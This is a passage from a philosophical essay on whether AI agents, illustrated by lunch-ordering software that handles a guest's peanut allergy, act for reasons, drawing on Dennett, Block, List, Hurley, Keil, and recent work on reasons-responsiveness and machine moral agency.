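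A denier can still appeal to the rudimentary perspective. Baker's dog has a point of view, and we naturally assume that there is something it is like to be her. If even minimal agency requires that, the lunch software isn't a minimal agent unless it is conscious, and Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that any AI agent is. But the argument then depends on the claim that nothing can act for a reason unless it is conscious, and no longer on "I". Baker didn't argue for that claim in her 1981 paper. She set aside whether machines can think at all and gave them the benefit of the doubt.

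## The argument from prediction and interpretation

The argument from functionalism depends on finding something inside a machine that does the job of a belief. Another argument starts from how we predict the machine's behavior. Anyone who knows what the lunch software is for, and who sees the guest's email arrive, can predict that the software will remove the noodles. The easy way is to suppose that it wants to feed the guests and now believes that one of them can't eat peanuts. If suppositions like these keep giving correct predictions, and nothing simpler works as well, perhaps that is all it takes to have beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this view interpretivism.

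### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett explained the idea with a chess-playing computer. Suppose you are playing against it and want to know whether it will take your knight.

If you knew the state of every component in a chess computer, you could predict its move by tracing the currents through the machine. Dennett calls this approach the physical stance. It would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. In practice we take the physical stance towards computers mainly when they break down. For example, you can predict without knowing any chess that a computer full of flood water won't make a move.

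You could also predict the machine's move by following its program step by step. This is the design stance, and it gives the right answer as long as the machine works as designed. We take the same stance towards an alarm clock when we expect it to ring at seven because somebody set it to seven, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

Or you could ignore how the computer works and ask what it ought to do. You treat it as wanting to win and having information about where the pieces are. Taking the knight would lose it a rook a few moves later, so you predict that it will leave the knight alone. This is the intentional stance. Dennett thought that even in 1971 the best programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design, and that a human player's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent opponent.

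Predictions from the intentional stance are risky because they fail if the machine breaks down or plays badly. They also don't usually single out one move. But as Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers*, a typical position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so it helps a lot to know that your opponent will probably choose one of those.

### From prediction to reasons

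An objector can turn this into an argument that machines act for reasons:

1. We can reliably predict and explain what some machines do by ascribing beliefs, desires and reasons to them.
2. No simpler description of those machines does as well.
3. If both of these things are true of a machine, it acts for reasons.
4. So some machines act for reasons.

The third premise can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, having reasons consists in successful ascription. In 1971 Dennett said only that we can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs to it, and that the prediction is the same whether we call them beliefs or something else. By 1981 he held that "all there is to being a true believer" is being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. On his view, whether a system has beliefs doesn't depend on the observer, who can choose whether to take the stance but not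 whether it works.

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends an evidential version of the argument. He thinks a system's being best explained as an intentional agent is good evidence that it really is one, especially if we can't do without that explanation. He compares this to gravity, which we believe in because it explains how things move, although gravity does not consist in our having a good explanation.

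Either version has to account for the manager who cares about the allergy but switches to risotto only because it is cheaper. We could predict the switch from either her concern for the guest or her wish to save money. To tell which one moved her, we have to ask what she would have done if the risotto had cost more.

List's account of control covers this. He takes free will to require intentional agency, alternatives to choose between, and control over what one does. He says that a mental state controls an action if the agent wouldn't have acted that way without it, and would have acted that way with it in other, similar circumstances. So the objector should say that the allergy was the software's reason if "it believes that a guest is allergic" still predicts the order when the prices, the menu and the wording of the email change, and "it wants to save money" doesn't.

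The strong version has trouble when no such change would help. Suppose that "it wants the guests to stay well" and "it wants nobody to complain" predicted the same orders in every possible situation. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can be about equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. That is hard to accept about the manager, because it seems that she could have acted from one of these concerns and not the other, even if nothing she would ever do could show which. The evidential version allows for this, since it takes her behaviour to be only a sign of her reasons.

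### The thermostat

We can correctly predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by assuming that it wants the room to be at twenty degrees and believes the room is at eighteen. Deniers reply that predictive success is too easy a test of whether a machine acts for reasons, because even a thermostat passes it.

Dennett considers an even less promising case, the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that it stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But the intentional stance tells us nothing new here, because we already knew that the lectern wasn't going anywhere and made up the belief and the desire to fit.

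The second premise rules out the thermostat. "It switches on when the temperature falls below the setting" is a simple description of the design, and it lets us predict everything we could predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to the thermostat. For this reason, List denies that thermostats have free will. He thinks we should ascribe free will to a system only where treating it as an agent that makes choices is clearly the better explanation.

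Dennett himself is less strict. He puts the thermostat at the bottom of a scale and says that no single point on the way up marks the start of real belief. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different equipment, so there is very little to make its state a belief about heat. But suppose we give it an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, its inner states have more functions, and it becomes harder to connect them to something else without changing them. The lunch software is a long way up this scale. Somebody could connect it to a water tank, but then its incoming messages would be about water, and it would go into different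 states in response.

A denier may still suspect that the better explanation is better only for people who aren't clever enough to manage without it. Dennett answers with a story about Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But they miss something real if they don't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways and the market would have reacted the same way.

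Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this idea more exact with a picture of 900 dots, each black or white. We can send any such picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form black bars with a few stray specks, a shorter message will do, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". He proposes that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds that description. A description in terms of beliefs and desires is of this kind. It leaves out most of the detail and is sometimes wrong, but it saves an enormous amount of calculation.

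The guest could report her allergy in Portuguese, forward a letter from her doctor, or mention what happened the last time she ate satay. The software could cancel the noodles by using the caterer's order form or by sending an email. In all these cases, somebody can't eat peanuts and the lunch ends up without any. A description of the form and the email program would leave out this common pattern. The thermostat has only one way of detecting the cold and one way of responding to it, so a description of its design would leave out no such pattern.

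The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that being predictable from the intentional stance is enough for something to act for reasons, but not against an objector who keeps the second premise. That objector will have to accept, though, that there is no sharp line between things that act for reasons and things that don't.

### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block describes a machine that behaves perfectly but, he argues, has no intelligence at all. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When you type a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When you answer, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. To give the machine a consistent personality,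 the programmers might write all its replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

A table like this could handle the lunch. One entry would begin with the manager's instruction, continue with an email about peanuts and end with a command to cancel the noodles. The intentional stance would predict the machine's behaviour very well. The second premise would be true of the machine too, because "it wants to give the guests food they can eat" sums up a vast number of entries. But it is hard to believe the allergy is the machine's reason for cancelling the noodles. A programmer once imagined such a guest, thought about what to do and wrote down the answer, and the machine only looked it up.

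Block says a machine can have programmers and still have intelligence of its own. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would belong to it, just as ours belongs to us even if our parents did a great deal to produce it. The table has no intelligence of its own because somebody else thought of every clever thing it prints. Block compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The table fails Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's marionette test for the same reason.

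Nobody could build the table, because even with only ten plausible choices for each word, a hundred-word email could take 10^100 forms, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

The table's physical impossibility doesn't save the strong version, which is about what it is to have beliefs and reasons. If the table would have none, then having them can't just be a matter of behaving in the right way. A defender could restrict the claim to machines that would fit in our universe, but then he would be admitting that something besides behaviour matters, and that the laws of physics merely ensure that machines that behave in the right way have it. He could also insist that the table does act for reasons, but few people will agree.

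The table's impossibility supports the evidential version. Dennett observes that making a system handle even ten per cent more inputs tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. A system of limited size that can still handle them must have some efficient way of representing things. So if a real machine responds sensibly to an endless variety of emails, we can infer that it isn't looking up the answers. Its behaviour is good evidence even if such behaviour could in principle be faked, just as a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive even though licences can be forged.

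Block's argument also gives the denial only limited support, because he claims only that one kind of processing rules out intelligence. He says the table lacks a certain "richness", which may have to do with applying general principles, but admits he can't say much more about it. He even allows that Martians could be intelligent with a psychology very unlike ours. A denier who compares language models to the table still has to show that the models store their answers instead of working them out.

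### Reading the weights

Deniers can also reply that engineers can read the lunch software's code and all the numbers, called weights, in its language model, whereas we have to guess a stranger's thoughts. So reasons may be only a convenient way of talking for people who haven't looked inside.

This is a good reply when the program is a hand-written rule that removes dishes containing peanuts. With a large trained network, it is less clear what engineers learn by inspecting the program. The code specifies how to multiply and add the weights, but much the same code could run a model that writes sonnets. Training produced the weights, and nobody chose them one by one. Dennett's design stance requires a description that divides a system into parts with functions, which a list of billions of numbers doesn't provide. The engineers can find out what the model will do with an email by running a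 copy of it, but they can't learn from a single run which features of the email led to the result.

Dennett uses the example of the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of squares that are each on or off. A single rule determines each square's next state based on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Some groups of squares move across the grid and collide, and in principle they could be used to build a computer that plays chess. By one estimate, this computer would cover about ten trillion squares. Someone who knew only the rule could predict the next chess move by calculating all those squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that the computer was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one. Nothing is hidden from either person, but only the second knows what is going on.

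List makes a related point about causes. When we explain an action, we look for things we could change to alter the action systematically. With people, these are usually beliefs and intentions, because the state of any particular set of neurons is too specific. That is why giving someone information usually works better than interfering with her brain. The same seems to be true of the lunch software. If you want it to drop a dish, you tell it that a guest is allergic rather than look for the right weights to alter.

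This could change if researchers found a description of the model's workings that did better than talk of reasons. If they found that it drops a dish whenever certain words appear near the dish's name, the allergy would no longer explain the order, and the second premise would be false of this machine. But if they found states that kept track of who could eat what and adjusted the order to fit, they would have learned how the software acts on the allergy, and it would be odd to conclude that it doesn't act on it.

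Moreover, if a complete account of a machine's mechanism showed that it doesn't act for reasons, a complete account of the brain would show that we don't either. If neuroscience were finished, a scientist could predict from the manager's neurons that she will change the order. If she would still be acting for a reason, then predicting a machine's behavior from its weights doesn't show that the machine lacks one. If she wouldn't, then nobody acts for reasons, and machines are not a special case.

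A denier might answer that we still need to cite reasons to explain people, but not to explain machines. But then whether something has reasons would depend on how much scientists know, and a machine that nobody understood would stop having reasons once somebody did. Dennett thinks it would be intolerable to count something as a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's.

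List is open to the same complaint when he suggests that an AI system might qualify once it is so complex that other explanations become "practically infeasible". He is more convincing when he says that a description of the parts, however complete, doesn't compete with a description of the agent. But that makes it harder for him to dismiss the chess computer on the grounds that we can describe it without mentioning choice, as a function that takes each position to the next one. He concedes in a footnote that if we have to define this function by saying which move scores highest, we may not have removed choice from the description. Defining it without the scores might require something like one of Block's tables.

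### The imitation hypothesis

Deniers can make better use of Block's man with the two grandmasters. Language models learned from text written by people who act for reasons. A system that is good at continuing such text will produce text that fits the pattern of acting for reasons, whether or not it has reasons of its own. So deniers should also expect the intentional stance to succeed. Gravity is a convincing explanation partly because nothing else would lead us to expect the same movements, whereas training on human text gives us another explanation for what language models produce.

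This weakens the evidential version but doesn't defeat it. Nobody had written about this guest, this caterer and this menu, so the software can't simply have repeated what someone else decided. List cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that accurate beliefs about the world might be very useful for predicting words. If so, training for prediction could produce beliefs as a by-product, much as evolution produced ours. They say that whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

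The two hypotheses lead us to expect different mistakes. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, says that a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A system that has learned only chess adapts well, but only within chess. A language model can deal with almost any subject, but it may have the sensitivity to wording that worried Perrier and Bennett, which we would also expect in a mere imitator. If the system avoids peanuts when the caterer sends the menu as a list but orders them when the menu is a table, the allergy doesn't explain its orders as well as we thought.

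But suppose the machine's order avoids the allergen through every change of wording and format, and no longer avoids it once the guest writes again to say that her test results were wrong. A defender of the imitation hypothesis must then say that the imitator keeps track of whether the guest is allergic and chooses the food accordingly. It is hard to see how that differs from what the objector already said. So the evidential version of the argument survives, but its strength depends on how the particular machine does in cases like these.

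### What "as if" has to mean

Ward says only that AI systems can behave as if they had beliefs and goals. He takes the intentional stance because it lets him describe the systems without deciding whether they really have any. A denier can likewise keep predicting the software by its reasons and insist that this is a figure of speech. But the manager also behaves as if the allergy mattered to her. To show that it doesn't really matter to the software, the denier has to name something that she has and the software lacks.

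The difference between acting for reasons and only behaving as if one had them could be consciousness. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a distinction that Velasquez drew in a dispute about whether companies have intentions. Velasquez held that a person's beliefs and purposes literally reside in a conscious mind, while a company has them only in an "as-if" sense. If the same is true of software, "as if" has a clear meaning, and no amount of successful prediction could show that an unconscious machine acts for reasons. But those who deny that machines act for reasons would need to argue that doing so requires consciousness. List thinks that the two are conceptually separate, though he acknowledges that some philosophers disagree.

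A denier who doesn't want to rely on consciousness can reply that when we take the intentional stance, we do the reasoning. We work out that the allergy counts in favour of risotto, and then we predict that the software will order risotto. The method doesn't require the software to see that the allergy counts in favour of anything. The manager does see it, and the denier can say that this is why the allergy is her reason for changing the order and not merely a fact that makes the change sensible.

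## Must an agent recognise its reasons as reasons?

Deniers say that the manager sees the allergy as counting in favour of risotto and that the software doesn't. This argument relies on the recognition requirement, the general principle that an agent acts for a reason only if it takes that reason to count in favour of the act. If this principle is right, sensible behaviour alone can't show that a machine acts for reasons.

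The principle is attractive because a consideration can affect what someone does without being her reason for doing it. Suppose the manager once saw a school friend collapse after eating a peanut, and the word "peanut" has made her jumpy ever since. She reads the guest's email, flinches, and hits the key that cancels the order. The guest's allergy helps to explain the cancellation, but it wasn't her reason for cancelling. It triggered a movement without her treating it as a reason for anything.

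### How much recognition?

Philosophers disagree about what treating something as a reason involves. Christine Korsgaard gives a demanding account. In a passage quoted in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein 2026), she describes our capacity to assess the possible grounds of our actions, ask whether they are good reasons, and regulate what we do accordingly. T. M. Scanlon asks for less. He thinks that taking something as a reason basically means having a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason for acting. Mark Schroeder asks for less still. On his view, the considerations we take as reasons strike us with a certain salience, so that we find ourselves thinking about them when we think about the act.

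Korsgaard's standard would require the software to be able to ask whether the allergy is a good reason to drop the noodles, and to act on its answer. Schroeder's might be met if the allergy keeps coming up whenever the software considers the menu, provided that software can think at all.

The requirement also seems to explain why the mountaineer didn't let go for a reason. His wish to be rid of the other man made his hand open, but he didn't open it in view of anything that counted in favour of opening it. The requirement doesn't, however, supply what Davidson's account lacked, an explanation of what it is for attitudes to cause an action "in the right way". Suppose the mountaineer first concludes that the other man's weight really does count in favour of letting go, and this conclusion appals him so much that his hand opens. He has recognised the reason, and his recognition has caused the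 movement, but he still hasn't let go for that reason. So recognition also has to cause the action in the right way, and deniers are no closer than anyone else to saying what that way is.

### Animals, infants and people in a hurry

Baker's dog, who digs where she buried her bone, seems to act for a reason. Few people would say that she judges the bone's location to count in favour of digging. If she acts for a reason without making that judgement, then at least the demanding forms of the recognition requirement are too strong.

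Hans-Johann Glock argues in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019) that the higher animals can act for reasons, and that this ability differs from the capacity to reflect on reasons. Like Dancy, he thinks that reasons are facts, not states of mind. To act for a reason is then to act in the light of the facts as one sees them, and a dog can do that without thinking about her own thoughts.

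Keil rejects the argument. He points out in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism* that a fact nobody has noticed doesn't move anyone, which is why Glock has to add "as one sees them". But with that addition, Keil argues, what matters is that the agent acts in the light of the fact, and so adopts it as a reason, rather than the fact itself. Keil holds that reasons come into existence only when someone adopts them as reasons, and that animals can't do this because they take no part in the practice of giving and accepting reasons. He thinks they can't represent what they believe as counting for or against an action. On his view, only the people watching the dog see the bone's location as a reason for it to dig.

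It is unclear whether this reply rules out the lunch software, because language agents appear to take part in that practice. They give reasons when asked and change their plans when someone gives them better ones. Keil would have to say that the software only appears to take part, but his argument is about animals without language and doesn't explain what more real participation would require.

Infants raise a different difficulty. A child who can't act for reasons grows into an adult who can, but not on any particular day. Keil accepts this but denies that it supports crediting infants or animals with reasons. Some men are plainly bald and others plainly aren't, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Our vocabulary for the mind fits healthy adult human beings, and we are unsure what to say about infants and robots. Keil's reply is a fair objection to anyone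 who argues that everything has a little of the ability because it comes in degrees. But if we are unsure what to say about robots, the denier can't confidently conclude that a machine doesn't act for reasons just because it falls short of an adult.

In *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), Susan Hurley argued that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where their reasons are tied to particular contexts. An animal might work out from a few fights who outranks whom in its group, yet fail a puzzle of the same form about food. Hurley thought such reasons are the agent's own only if two conditions hold. The first is holism, which means roughly that the agent's behaviour depends on how several of its states combine and not on a single stimulus. The second is that the agent can make mistakes. She did not require inferential promiscuity, the ability to use any piece of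 information in any piece of reasoning.

The lunch software can meet Hurley's conditions without much difficulty. The sentence about the allergy leads it to remove the noodles only in combination with a goal and a record of what is on order. The software can also make mistakes. It might misread "I used to be allergic to peanuts" as reporting a current allergy, drop the noodles, and put them back after a second email. A denier could say that this is a mistake only by the manager's standards, as a stopped clock is wrong only by ours. But the software put the noodles back because the order no longer fitted the goal it was working towards, and no clock resets itself because it has detected that it is slow. This leaves open whether the goal is really the software's own.

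The comparison with animals can also support a more sceptical conclusion. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with Hurley that a wide range of systems lies between full intentional agents and bundles of habits, and that this range is worth mapping, but he doubts that the everyday concepts of belief, desire and reason are the right ones to use. If he is right about animals, the same may be true of machines, and "Was the allergy its reason?" may often have no useful answer. That would count against the objector, who answers yes, without vindicating the denier, who answers no.

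Haste is the hardest case for the requirement, because it involves people whose agency nobody doubts. At a party, the manager sees the guest lift a satay stick to her mouth and knocks it out of her hand. The manager acts because of the peanuts, but she has no time to judge that they count in favour of doing so. Defenders of the requirement usually reply that she only needed to be disposed to make that judgement. If someone asked her afterwards, she would say that the sauce had peanuts in it and stand by that as a good reason. This is a sensible way to weaken the requirement, but the software would also produce the answer that the dish had peanuts in it. The difference must now lie in whether that answer reports what really produced the software's behaviour.

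A recognition requirement strict enough to exclude all machines by definition is likely to exclude dogs and perhaps small children too. Keil accepts this result for animals. Deniers who don't accept it have to find something that dogs and hurried managers have and software lacks. Some point to the needs of living things, but that argument is no longer about recognising reasons.

### The regress

The requirement also has an internal problem. Suppose recognition is a judgement, such as "the guest's allergy counts in favour of cancelling the noodles". The manager could make that judgement and go on eating her sandwich, so something has to get her from the judgement to the cancellation. If the judgement leads her to cancel without her taking it as a reason, then something can move an agent directly, and an objector will ask why the belief about the allergy couldn't have done so. If she must also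 judge that her first judgement counts in favour of cancelling, she could make that second judgement and still go on eating, so she'll need a third.

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles adds the premise that the conclusion follows from them. When he does, the tortoise asks for a further premise, that the conclusion follows from all the premises so far. The story is usually taken to show that inferring is something you do, and that accepting more premises is no substitute for doing it.

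A defender of the requirement can also deny that recognition is a separate judgement. On this view, taking the allergy as a reason means treating it in a certain way. The manager drops the noodles, doesn't change her mind for a discount, looks for another dish if the risotto has sold out, and goes back to the noodles if it turns out the guest can eat peanuts. This stops the regress. It also makes recognition a pattern of dispositions, and we can find out whether the software has the same pattern by observing what it does.

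In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) describes a related regress and ends it differently. Any finite agent makes mistakes of attention and reasoning, so it needs something to watch for them. If the watching is itself reasoning, it relies on the ability it is supposed to check, and so needs to be watched too. Sarma concludes that the regress must end in an alarm that works without inference and interrupts what the agent is doing. The example is a pilot whose instruments contradict one another in a storm. She stops because flying on under those instruments is out of the question, not because she has calculated that stopping scores higher than carrying on.

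Sarma denies that current AI acts for reasons, yet this concedes a striking amount to those who think it does. If what makes someone responsive to a norm is ultimately an alarm that goes off without any judgement, deniers can't object to a machine just because it responds without judgement. They have to show that it has the wrong kind of alarm, or none.

### A machine that stores its reasons

Other objectors accept the recognition requirement and argue that some machines satisfy it. Engineers can, after all, write the reasons down. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, describe a design for doing this. A normal AI agent uses one process to decide both what would achieve its goal and what it may do. GRACE separates them. Applied to the lunch order, it would work roughly as follows:

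1. A person or committee, called the Moral Advisor, looks at a past order and says that sending the noodles was not permissible because a guest couldn't eat peanuts, and that the system should have chosen a safe dish instead.
2. The Moral Module adds this to its stock of reasons. Each reason links a morally relevant fact to a kind of action that the fact calls for.
3. When a new email arrives, the Moral Module uses formal logic to derive which kinds of action are permissible. If considerations conflict, such as the guest's safety and her wish to keep her medical history private, it has to work out which takes priority.
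4. The Decision-Making Module, which can contain a language model or almost any other AI agent, picks the best way of getting lunch within those limits.
5. A Guard checks the chosen step and blocks it if it isn't permissible.

Jahn and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist that has to respect a patient's confidentiality but also recognise when a risk of self-harm calls for disclosure. They report two small implementations by one of them, one using reinforcement learning and the other using language models.

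Such a system would contain an explicit record that the allergy calls for a different dish, and this record would help determine what it ordered. That looks a good deal like Scanlon's belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason. A language model without extra modules can also write, when asked about the order, that the allergy counts against the noodles, that the price counts slightly in their favour, and that the allergy matters more. But we don't know that this text reflects what produces the order, whereas a GRACE system, if it works as designed, derives the permissible dishes from the recorded reasons.

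Jahn and colleagues say they take an "as-if" approach to moral agency and set the philosophical question aside, and they don't claim to have built a moral agent. Their caution suggests the denier's reply, which is that a system can encode a reason without the reason governing it. An example from Sarma fits this reply. A courtroom recording and a witness may both produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene", but only the witness has an obligation to tell the truth and can fulfil or violate it.

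The comparison is unfair to GRACE as it stands, because nothing the recording does depends on the sentence it contains, whereas in GRACE the recorded reason changes the lunch. If "governed" means that the reason makes a regular and intelligible difference to what happens, then the reason governs the system, so the denier must mean something stronger by the word.

One suggestion is that the system can't question its reasons. In GRACE, the Moral Advisor has the final say, and if the committee decided that peanut allergies are a reason to order more peanuts, the module would adopt that reason and reason from it just as carefully. Podschwadek (2017) argues in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?* that a moral agent must be able to consider its own beliefs and desires, decide whether they are good reasons, and endorse the rules it follows because it finds them valid, not because someone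 has built them in. Podschwadek concludes, awkwardly for engineers, that a machine able to endorse a moral rule could also find the rule incoherent and decide to break it. By that standard, software that truly recognised the allergy as a reason could also consider it and decide to send the noodles anyway.

This reply shows that GRACE lacks what Korsgaard describes, but it is less clear that it shows GRACE doesn't act for reasons. Podschwadek's demand is a condition on moral agents. The account of reasons he borrows from Bernard Williams allows anything in an agent's motivational make-up to be a reason it acts on, even a basic desire for food. He also allows that animals act on their beliefs and desires although they can't reflect on them. A five-year-old who hands back a biscuit because her friend can't have nuts acts for a reason, even if she relies entirely on what her mother told her and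 doesn't question it.

### Optimisation and norms

Sarma has a bolder explanation of what is missing, and it is meant to cover every system that engineers build by optimisation. Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. "No dishes containing peanuts" is a rule. "Don't endanger your guests" is a norm, and it applies to shared frying oil, mislabelled sauces and dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Something that responds to norms, Sarma argues, must satisfy two conditions:

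1. Incommensurability: it treats some boundaries as absolute, so that crossing one is impermissible and not just costly.
2. Apophatic responsiveness: it halts at once when it detects a threat to such a boundary, even if going on has the highest expected value.

The argument that language models fail both conditions is based on how companies train them. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program learns from the comparisons to give any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on those scores. Honesty, politeness, brevity and safety must all be combined in that score, because the mathematics of training requires a single number to improve. Any of them can therefore be traded for enough of the others, which violates the first condition. The model also always produces either what its training has favoured or, by chance, something less favoured. It therefore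 never stops for the reason that going on would be wrong, which violates the second condition.

The inference from the training to the trained system is doubtful. The single score is used during training. When the lunch software receives the guest's email, the model runs on numbers that training has already fixed, and it need not look up a score. How those numbers make it behave is a separate question from how they were set. Natural selection also favoured only one thing, leaving descendants, and it produced people who wouldn't sell their children at any price. Sarma answers comparisons with people by saying that people use optimisation without consisting of it, while maximisation determines every change of state in a language model. But that is a claim about what training has produced, and the use of a single score in training doesn't establish it.

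Some machines also seem to satisfy the conditions easily. A fuse, for example, cuts the power when the current gets too high. It makes no inference, and it doesn't weigh the danger of fire against the inconvenience of losing power. Sarma would surely say that a fuse responds to a physical threshold and not to a norm. That is true, but the two conditions were supposed to explain what it is to respond to a norm, and Sarma calls them jointly sufficient. They don't explain this if we must already know that the boundary is a norm *for the system*.

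GRACE is a more serious test than a fuse. Its Guard blocks an impermissible step even if the step would serve the goal well, and its reasons can cover shared frying oil as well as peanuts if the Moral Advisor has dealt with similar cases. Sarma allows that a logic-based system might escape the argument if maximising an objective doesn't determine everything it does. A GRACE system containing a language model appears to qualify, although the Guard may need to reason about whether a step is of a forbidden kind, which Sarma's alarm isn't supposed to do.

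Even if the argument succeeds, it would show only that the lunch software can't treat the guest's safety as non-negotiable. But most of our reasons are negotiable. The manager weighs taste, price and delivery time against one another, and when she chooses mushroom risotto because it is cheaper than seafood, she acts for a reason without recognising any absolute boundary. The argument wouldn't refute the claim that software does the same.

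### Responsiveness to reasons

If requiring recognition is too demanding and requiring only a trigger is not demanding enough, an intermediate condition might suffice. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed one candidate, reasons-responsiveness, for their theory of moral responsibility. It is the capacity to detect reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) presents the weak form, in which the agent has a mechanism that, in at least one alternative situation, would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it.

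The software's first decision, to order noodles, meets this test if there is some possible situation in which there is sufficient reason to order something else, and the software registers that reason and orders something else. Such a situation occurred about an hour later. The software is therefore at least weakly responsive to reasons, if it can recognise them at all.

Sekatskaya thinks that current language models arguably show some of this capacity. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims conflict. Someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel can't be both perfectly honest and perfectly kind about it, and she has no fixed procedure for deciding what to say. A model in that position has to judge what honesty and harm amount to in that case. Semler (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about moral reasons in *On Artificial Moral Agency*. Semler agrees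 that a machine could in principle be a moral agent, even without being conscious, but holds that existing systems lack mental states and have only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "recognise". If it means only that the mechanism detects a fact that happens to be a reason, then a thermostat is weakly responsive, because it would behave differently if the room were warm enough. If it means that the mechanism takes the fact *to be* a reason, then the definition keeps the recognition requirement instead of replacing it.

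The weak form is also easy to satisfy, because it is enough that the agent would respond to a reason in one alternative situation. Software that would cancel the noodles only if the email came in capital letters on a Tuesday would pass. Fischer and Ravizza themselves thought that responsibility requires more, including a pattern of receptiveness to reasons that an outsider can understand. An agent that drops the noodles because of a peanut allergy ought to drop the seafood risotto because of a shellfish allergy, and ought to give more weight to a dangerous allergy than to a mild dislike. Present systems can pass or fail this stronger test, and no doubt differ in how far they meet it.

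### A test for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a more demanding condition that we could still check from outside, which is commitment to a norm. A committed person is ready to criticise herself, or to accept criticism, and to try to do better. Being disposed to follow a norm isn't enough for commitment, and it isn't necessary either, since people fall short of norms they are sincerely committed to. In Fleig-Goldstein's terms, software that cancels the noodles without any such commitment shows mere conformance and deserves no praise. Fleig-Goldstein thinks it is hopeless, for the foreseeable future, to look inside the machine for a belief that it *ought* to protect the guests, because we have no reliable way of reading such states even in human brains.

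Fleig-Goldstein's test for commitment is behavioural. A system has a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if, when its limits change, it changes how it thinks and so keeps performing as well as those limits allow. Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for commitment, and that the limits at which the system stops adapting indicate how strong the commitment is.

We can easily test the lunch software's commitment to the guest's safety by limiting its computing time. With plenty of time, it might check the ingredients of every dish on the menu. Suppose we cut that time by nine tenths. If it works down the menu as before, runs out of time halfway and orders a dish it hasn't checked, its earlier checking wasn't much of a commitment to her safety. If it checks only the dish it means to order, or asks the caterer for something without nuts, it has found a new way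 to protect her. We can also restrict its memory and see whether it remembers the allergy and forgets the seating plan. People show their commitments in the same way, as when a manager who hasn't slept, and knows it, asks a colleague to look over the order.

This improves on the weak form of reasons-responsiveness, because a system that just happened to be sensitive to one phrase wouldn't pass. It also gives the objector something definite to look for, but it doesn't clearly satisfy a denier who wants recognition. A video player that lowers the picture quality when the processor overheats keeps the film running as well as it can, and nobody thinks it is committed to the film. Fleig-Goldstein might say that the player has no strategy to change, only a setting to turn down. But the proposal identifies strategies by the choices we can observe, and from outside, turning down a setting looks like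 one of those. The test needs an account of which adjustments count. With the lunch software too, we would want to know whether it had worked out a new approach or fallen back on one an engineer had prepared.

Fleig-Goldstein treats adapting in this way as evidence of a commitment, without claiming that it *is* having one. On this view, passing the test reveals whatever the commitment consists in, much as a good score on a recall test reveals a memory. A denier who rejects this evidence will have to explain why the same behaviour is good evidence about the manager.

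### Killing for the right reasons

With lunch, little seems to depend on whether the guest avoided the peanuts for the right reason or by a fortunate mechanism. With weapons, some philosophers think that a great deal does. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision about each one. They offer two objections to using them. The first is that good moral judgement can't be reduced to rules for a machine to follow. The second would apply even to weapons that chose their targets as well as any human soldier:

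1. There is a serious moral objection to letting something decide matters of life and death if it can't act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, a thing must have beliefs and desires, or else an attitude of taking something to be a reason.
3. Autonomous weapons can't have any of these.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting them decide matters of life and death.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with examples of soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's people. He breaks no rules and kills only those he may lawfully kill, but most of us would still be disturbed by his presence in the army. We would also hesitate to send a sociopath to whom moral considerations mean nothing, even if he followed his orders exactly. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath. They don't regard the objection as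 absolute, and accept that it could be right to use such weapons if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

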